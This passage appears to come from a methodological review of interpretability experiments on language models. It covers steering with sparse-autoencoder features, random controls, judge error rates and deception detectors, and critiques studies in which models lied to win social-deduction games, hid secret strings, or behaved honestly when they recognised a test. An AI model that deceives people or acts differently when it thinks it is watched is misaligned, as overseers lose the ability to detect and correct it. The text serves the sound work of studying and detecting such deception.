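| 578 | 8 (26.7%) | 66 (33.3%) |

The standard error of a difference between two accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ questions, is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With feature 1053, AIME accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points with a standard error of 10.9, so the loss of two problems could easily be chance. GPQA accuracy fell by 24.2 points with a standard error of 4.2, which is far too large a drop to be chance. Feature 0 also had a clear effect on GPQA (17.7 points, standard error 4.5), but feature 578 did not (4.5 points, standard error 4.8).

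The formula is meant for runs on different questions. These two runs used the same ones, so it is better to count the questions whose result changed. The AIME result for feature 0 would still not be significant at the 5% level. Even if steering lost five problems and gained none, a two-sided test gives a p-value of 6%. Detecting a real drop from 26.7% to 20% four times out of five would take more than 600 separate questions per condition. Galichin and colleagues' gain of four AIME problems, or 13 points, is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 12.5 points if each problem counted once.

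The abstract of Ma and colleagues' paper says that steering yields "minimal changes", which is right for feature 578 but wrong for the other two on GPQA. Their main text says "minimal changes or degradations", which is closer. The degradation still doesn't show that the features matter for reasoning. It is useful to split accuracy into two parts:

$$\text{accuracy}=r\times a$$

Here $r$ is the share of outputs from which the grading program can read an answer, and $a$ is the accuracy on those outputs. If the model steered with feature 1053 was guessing among four options whenever it answered, $a$ was 25% and $r$ was about 55%. If it reasoned as well as before whenever it answered, $a$ was 37.9% and $r$ was about 36%. In that case, steering would have harmed only the format or completeness of the answers.

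Counting the readable answers would distinguish these two cases. So would comparing the probabilities the steered model gives to the four answer letters, since no output then goes missing. If $a$ itself has fallen, the next step is to steer in random directions with the same relative push. Ma and colleagues, who steered at twice the feature's highest activation, report no such control. If random directions do as much harm, the push has damaged the model in general. If only the candidate feature does, the experimenter still needs to test simple recall questions, because steering a feature that matters specifically for reasoning should leave performance on those mostly unchanged.

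### When a clear effect is the wrong effect

An effect can exceed its random controls and still be the opposite of what the experimenter wanted. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied features in Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish names the model knows from names it doesn't. Vicentino hoped to improve the model's calibration, so that it would answer when it knew and refuse when it didn't.

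The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.814, but steering with it had no effect on calibration. Setting the top 200 features (about 0.3% of the dictionary) to zero had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations from that of random sets of 200, which would count as a success by the usual standard.

Vicentino then had Claude judge whether the answers were correct. On names the model was supposed to know, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. The remaining outputs, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. A score based only on how rarely the model refused on known names would have improved by seven percentage points, even though the model no longer gave any correct answers. Vicentino concludes that the intervention induced hallucinations.

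The random comparison showed that these 200 features affect the output more than other sets do, but it couldn't show whether the change was good. The result also depends on how one draws the random sets. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so 200 features drawn from the whole dictionary would be an easy baseline to beat. Random features that are active on the same prompts are a fairer baseline.

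*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) used active random features as controls in a study of multiple-choice questions. It steered features by one, two and four standard deviations and checked whether the effect on the answer margin grew at each step. The effect did grow at each step for 51.8% of the pairs of selected feature and question, but also for 46.6% of the pairs with a random feature. Steering harder tends to have a larger effect in almost any direction, so an effect that grows with steering strength is weak evidence for a feature unless it grows more reliably than it does for random features.

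### Checking the judge

In Vicentino's experiment, the model's starting accuracy was only 8% on questions about names it supposedly knows. The model may not know much about them, the questions may be too hard, or the judge may be rejecting correct answers. To find out which, a person can read a sample of the raw outputs and mark them without knowing the judge's verdicts or which outputs came from the steered model.

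The same sample gives the judge's error rates. Suppose the judge detects a behaviour in a share $s$ of the outputs that contain it and wrongly reports it in a share $f$ of those that don't. If the true rate is $p$, the judge will report

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

If a judge has $s=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, and steering raises the true rate from 20% to 40%, the reported rate rises from 26% to 42%, which slightly understates the effect. If the steered text is odd enough that the judge detects only 60% of the cases in it, the reported rate after steering is 30%, so a real increase of 20 points is reported as 4.

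If the judge does better than chance and its error rates are the same in both conditions, its errors shrink the measured effect. Error rates that change with steering can hide an effect, create a false one or reverse it, so it is important to measure $s$ and $f$ separately on steered and unsteered outputs. Khan and colleagues' study had this problem: the phrase search they used to count refusals agreed less with another judge as steering got stronger. An experimenter who knows $s$ and $f$ can recover the true rate from $p=(q-f)/(s-f)$, though the result becomes very uncertain when $s$ and $f$ are close.

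A quicker check is to repeat the scoring with a judge from a different model family, or with the same judge and reworded instructions. If the effect disappears when "mentions coffee" becomes "is about coffee", the judge was probably counting words. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two language models can make the same mistake. The test prompts should be varied too. In a multiple-choice test, shuffling the options shows whether steering has only made the model more likely to answer A.

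### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. A "deception" feature that never activates in a set of artificial scenarios may be working correctly, because the model recognised the scenarios as tests and behaved honestly. The experimenter can read the outputs to find cases where the model mentions the test. To find cases where it doesn't, the experimenter can rewrite the scenarios to look like ordinary use, with realistic names, documents and errors, and see whether the behaviour changes.

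Steering offers another check. The experimenter finds a direction in the model's activations that separates obvious tests from ordinary requests, suppresses it while the model works through the scenarios, and counts the bad behaviour again. If deception rises from 2% to 10%, but only to 3% when the experimenter steers equally strongly in random directions, the original evaluation probably underestimated how often the model deceives. The experimenter should also retest the feature on the new outputs, since they contain more deception for it to detect.

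The increase would mean very little without the random directions for comparison. In He and colleagues' refusal experiment, steering with a random feature nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, so arbitrary steering can make a model look less safe. The suppressed direction may also represent more than the idea of a test. Artificial scenarios tend to be implausible, so the direction may represent suspicion more generally, and suppressing it might make the model behave worse in real situations too. The experimenter can check this by suppressing the direction on real requests that contain something suspicious, such as a fraudulent invoice, and seeing whether the model still objects.

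## A worked diagnosis of deception features that did not respond

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had language models play a game in which lying was the easiest way to win. Features labelled for deception mostly did not activate during the lies, and steering more than 100 hand-picked features didn't stop the lying. The researchers conclude that automatic labels fail to detect or control deception. Any of the five faults could have produced these results, so the study is a good case for the whole procedure.

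### The game and the two SAEs

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted the game from Secret Hitler, a party game with two secret factions. The model starts from a prewritten transcript of the early rounds, in which it is the Fascist Leader and a candidate for president in round six. It wins if elected. Two other players demand to know its party. A rule forbids lying, but the prompt says that nobody enforces it and that the system can't detect lies. The model then writes its speech, and a claim to be a Liberal counts as a lie. Other versions replace the parties with neutral pairs such as snails and slugs.

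All 38 models lied at least once, in samples of 2 to 30 games per model. Llama 3.3 70B was in a group that lied in 90–100% of games.

For the firing test, the researchers used Gemma 2 with a Gemma Scope SAE of about 16,000 features and searched the feature labels for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". A feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. Four others, including "deception and betrayal" and "falsehoods in political speech", did not fire on most of the lies, but an appendix describes these two as "consistently flagged". If that means they fired, it contradicts the main text, but it may only mean that the label search found them.

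For steering, they used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They call it LlamaScope, but it is unrelated to the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire's public version has about 65,000 features and reads layer 50. Its dashboard steers features from −1 to +1, which the researchers describe as complete suppression and maximum activation. In the snail version, Llama led the slugs and claimed to be a snail. It still made that claim with the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" set to −1 and to +1.

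The hundred-odd features also included ones for identity and reporting, so "100+ deception-related features", the abstract's phrase, is too narrow a description. An appendix lists three exceptions to the failure:

- Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged the text.
- Raising a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty admissions.
- Raising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

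The detailed firing results come from Gemma and the steering results from Llama, so nobody can tell whether the features that failed to steer Llama also failed to fire in it.

### The test with unlabelled activations

DeLeeuw and colleagues also wrote 149 prompts that tempt a simulated stock trader to use inside information. They sorted the answers into "engagement" (the model made the trade), "helpful" (it found the trade but didn't make it) and "refusal" (everything else). They then averaged each feature's activation over the engagement and refusal groups and ranked the features by the difference, without using the features' labels. On a two-dimensional map of the activations, the two groups formed visible clusters with both a Goodfire SAE for an 8B Llama model and the one for the 70B model.

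The categories record whether the model traded, not whether it lied about trading, although the abstract describes this as separating deceptive from compliant responses. The top features in the smaller SAE are consistent with a separation based on trading alone. They include features labeled "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns", which would fire more when the model places an order. The clusters could also reflect the wording of the prompts, since the researchers built all 149 prompts by recombining phrases. Training a classifier on some phrasings and testing it on others would check for that.

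The SAE may also have been used with the wrong model. The reference list gives the 70B model as a compressed Llama 3.1, but the SAE was made for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. If the researchers ran that pair, they needed to check how well the SAE reconstructed the model's activations before interpreting any feature.

### The checkpoint

Llama lied in nearly every unsteered game, so it clearly has the behaviour. Suppressing the deception features could therefore have reduced lying substantially, but amplifying them could barely have increased it.

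It is less clear whether Llama represents its statement as a lie. A probe on layer 50 would help to settle this. The experimenter runs the snail transcript twice, once with the model as leader of the slugs and once with it as an ordinary snail, and records the activations on the words "I am a Snail". The words are the same in both runs, but they are a lie only in the first.

A probe could pass this test by detecting the assigned role, so the test set also needs liars with honest roles and truthful players with deceptive roles. *Telling FIBS* (2026) has 1,616 statements of each kind from Among Us, a game in which impostors hide among crewmates, and Llama 3.3 70B is one of the players. Most of these statements come from models instructed to lie or tell the truth, so the probe also has to work on the 313 truthful impostor statements made without such instructions.

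DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report training a probe. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained one on Microsoft's Phi-4 using other data. On players' speeches alone, it separated impostors from crewmates with an AUC of 0.984. This makes it plausible that Llama has the information too, although role and deception nearly coincide in the *Among Us* data.

A probe with a high AUC may still miss many deceptive runs when its threshold allows few false alarms. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%.

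### The dictionary

Five labelled features out of 16,000 are too few to show that Gemma's dictionary lacks a feature for lying. The secrecy feature did fire, but it may have responded to the secret roles rather than to lying, and there were no truthful games for comparison.

Other studies suggest that SAEs can keep the relevant information. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that probes on SAE features detected lies about as well as probes on raw activations in Gemma 2 27B. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested ten Goodfire features on Among Us. The feature labelled "The assistant should promote and embody honesty" separated impostors from crewmates with an AUC of 0.967, and "Acts of deception and dishonesty" reached 0.851. Four others scored exactly 0.500, the score of a feature that never fires. The two high-scoring features may again be detecting the impostor role rather than lying.

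To test the dictionary, the experimenter searches all its features on half of the matched snail games and tries the best ones on the other half. If a probe succeeds but no feature or small group of features does, the experimenter next tries another layer. This is easy for the smaller Gemma 2 models because they have public SAEs at every layer.

### The label

DeLeeuw and colleagues suspect that the labels are at fault, and the wording supports their suspicion. "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" sounds like a topic. A feature for that topic should fire on an article about con artists, but there is no reason to expect it to fire on a candidate who promises openness and claims to be a snail. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found a Goodfire feature that fits this explanation. It is labelled "Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness", but its AUC was 0.182, so it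 fired more for honest players. They suggest that it may respond when someone analyses deception. In their game, that could be a crewmate accusing an impostor.

However, the Secret Agenda prompt includes a lengthy discussion of deception, so a topic feature should fire somewhere in it. If the four Gemma features were silent on the whole prompt, not just on the model's speech, that would count against the topic explanation too.

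Testing the features on four kinds of text would distinguish between these readings: lies that don't mention lying, true statements worded like those lies, honest articles about deception, and honest accusations of lying. A feature that fires on the articles and accusations but not on the lies is working properly but tracks the topic of deception, so it should be labeled "discussion of deception".

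The firing test is also weak because some of its insider-trading examples came from an earlier study of GPT-4. In those examples, Gemma was processing GPT-4's lies rather than producing its own, so a feature that tracks Gemma's own intention to deceive could be working correctly and still not fire on them.

### The intervention

The dashboard does change the model. Suppressing a feature for bananas stopped Llama from mentioning bananas, and raising "Deceptive or manipulative tricks" to +1 made the text incoherent. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, give more relevant evidence. They steered six features of the same model, including one labeled "tactical deception", between −0.6 and +0.6. Suppression made the model more likely to say it was conscious, and amplification made it less likely. When they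 steered several deception features together on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the truthfulness score was 0.44 with suppression and 0.20 with amplification. But the main text gives no unsteered score and no results for random features, so the 0.20 may just reflect damage from amplification.

These results make a broken intervention unlikely, but the Secret Agenda study may still have missed a real effect. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report how many games they ran per feature. Suppose a feature cuts lying from 95% of games to 70%. A single game at −1 would still contain a lie 70% of the time, which would make the feature appear to have no effect. Running fifty games per setting would detect the drop about nine times in ten.

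The diagnosis also depends on whether −1 only switches a feature off, which would have no effect if the feature was already inactive, or subtracts its decoder direction, as Berg and colleagues' description of steering implies.

A finer measure than counting lies is the model's preference for the false answer after the opening words "I am a":

$$m=\log P(\text{Snail})-\log P(\text{Slug})$$

The experimenter measures $m$ at several strengths between −1 and +1 for the deception features and for 20 random features that are active in the game. The experimenter also runs Berg and colleagues' features, which are known to steer, on TruthfulQA at the same settings. If these still work and the deception features change $m$ no more than the random ones, the deception features have little influence on this lie. The same comparison with random features would explain the three-feature exception. DeLeeuw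 and colleagues suggest that the damaged text may have come from switching off something needed for both lying and playing the game, but switching off three random features might do the same damage.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also failed to stop Llama's deception by steering with Goodfire features. Weak steering left the impostors' play unchanged, and strong steering made them hallucinate. This second failure is useful, but it involved the same model and the same company's features, so it doesn't show that other dictionaries would fail too.

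### The evaluation

The prompt begins with an instruction to play "ruthlessly to win". DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents any claim about spontaneous deception. If the model treats the speech as a part in a game, it also may not be trying to deceive anyone. In that case, a feature for deceptive intent that did not activate would be working correctly.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They argue that existing test scenarios often fail to separate this from role-play, instruction-following or a learned reflex. They also criticise the insider-trading scenario on these grounds, because its prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot. They recommend changing what the model believes about its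 audience and checking whether its behaviour changes.

In the snail game, the experimenter can add one line saying that the other players have already seen the model's role card, so a lie can no longer help. If the model still claims to be a snail, it is probably acting out the part or following a habit. If it stops, its lie depended on what the others believed. A model playing a character well might stop too, so stopping is weaker evidence than continuing to lie.

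The reasoning that some models wrote before their speeches is evidence that their lying was not purely reflexive. Gemini 2.5 Pro considered how each player would vote and concluded that it could lie because nobody could check. But this planning took place inside the game, and the study has no such record for Llama.

Another problem is that the main version of the prompt includes a sample turn with the words "You are Player C, a Liberal", so a weak model that claims to be a Liberal may have confused the example with its own role. The printed snail prompt, the version used for steering, has no such line.

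The game is also unusual because it demands a direct answer. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied 1,100 games of Among Us and found that models mostly equivocated rather than lying outright. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, warn that deception prompted by a set goal may not reflect ordinary use. Features that fail when a direct answer is required might do better or worse on evasive answers.

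### The verdicts

| Possible fault | Verdict | Strength of the evidence | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama doesn't lie in the game | Ruled out | Strong: its group lied in 90–100% of games | None needed |
| The steering never reached the model | Very unlikely | Fairly strong: the banana feature worked, and one deception feature broke the text | A feature known to steer, at the same settings |
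| The labels name a topic, not an act | Likely | Moderate: the wording fits, and so does one feature in Among Us | Near-miss texts |
| The game elicits role-play or obedience | Likely to contribute | Moderate: the prompt assigns the role and demands ruthless play | Tell the model that the others know its role |
| Llama doesn't represent the lie as a lie | Unlikely | Weak: the successful probes are on other models | A probe on layer 50, with role and truth separated |
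| The dictionary has no feature for lying | Open | Weak: nobody searched it on matched games | A search on half of the games, then another layer |
| Steering had an effect that the study missed | Open | None: no game counts per feature | The change in $m$, compared with random features |

DeLeeuw and colleagues have good grounds to warn that someone who searches a dashboard for "deception" and turns down the features it finds shouldn't expect an honest model. Their subtitle, "Our Current Safety Tools Are Blind", goes much further. They tested labelled features from two SAEs and ran no probes on the lies, so they can't say that safety tools in general are blind. They also treat the failure as specific to deception because they could easily steer topics such as bananas. But removing a word is much easier than reversing a decision, and they steered no other decision for comparison.

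### Choosing features by their effect

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it uses sparse features to predict one model block's output from its input, instead of rebuilding the input. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer influence features in later ones.

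Lim and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 100 prompts that each contained a random string and an instruction, worded in various ways, to keep it hidden. The user then asked for the string. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if it didn't reveal the string, though a model that keeps a secret on instruction is arguably just obeying.

They started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential", traced the features connected to them, and kept a feature if steering it flipped an answer. This produced a list of 112 features, of which 108 are distinct because three appear more than once. Only two of the labels mention deception, and most are about secrecy, hiding or privacy.

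The main test steered the ten features that occurred in the most prompts. Negative steering made the model reveal the string in every case where it had withheld it. This is striking because incoherent text is unlikely to contain the right random string by accident. Positive steering was much less convincing. It turned 21% of the revealing answers into withholding ones, some of which may have been broken text. It also made the model reveal the string in 50% of the cases where it had withheld it.

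For controls, they drew 100 groups of ten from the rest of the list, so every control feature had already flipped an answer. These controls can show that the top ten are stronger than the other selected features, but not that the selected features are stronger than arbitrary ones.

Even the comparison within the list is unbalanced. The steering adds or subtracts five times a feature's own activation, so it affects only active features. By the researchers' counts, about 7.1 of the top ten were active in an average prompt. Each control feature was active in at most 55 of the 100 prompts, so a control group of ten averaged at most 5.5 active features. The top ten may have outperformed the controls partly because more of them were active.

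Lim and colleagues then compared the two most connected features with all 28 pairs from the other eight. Negative steering succeeded in 100% of cases for the top pair and in 45.8% on average for the others. They report $p<0.001$ for both this test and the main one. But if they computed $p$ by ranking the target among its controls, it could not be lower than $1/29$ (about 0.034) with 28 pairs or $1/101$ (about 0.01) with 100 groups.

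The two studies don't contradict each other. DeLeeuw and colleagues chose features mostly by label, which doesn't guarantee an effect, while Lim and colleagues kept only features that had already had an effect, so some success was certain. A fair test of Lim and colleagues' approach would select features on half of the prompts and measure their effects on the rest. The controls would be random features from the whole transcoder, active as often as the features being tested and selected by the same flipping rule.

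Running the snail game on Qwen3-4B with the same features would also show what the features represent. If suppressing them makes the model reveal hidden strings but not admit that it leads the slugs, they probably represent the instruction to keep something secret. If the model does both, the features affect concealment more generally, and the role-card test would still be needed to tell whether the model was trying to deceive.
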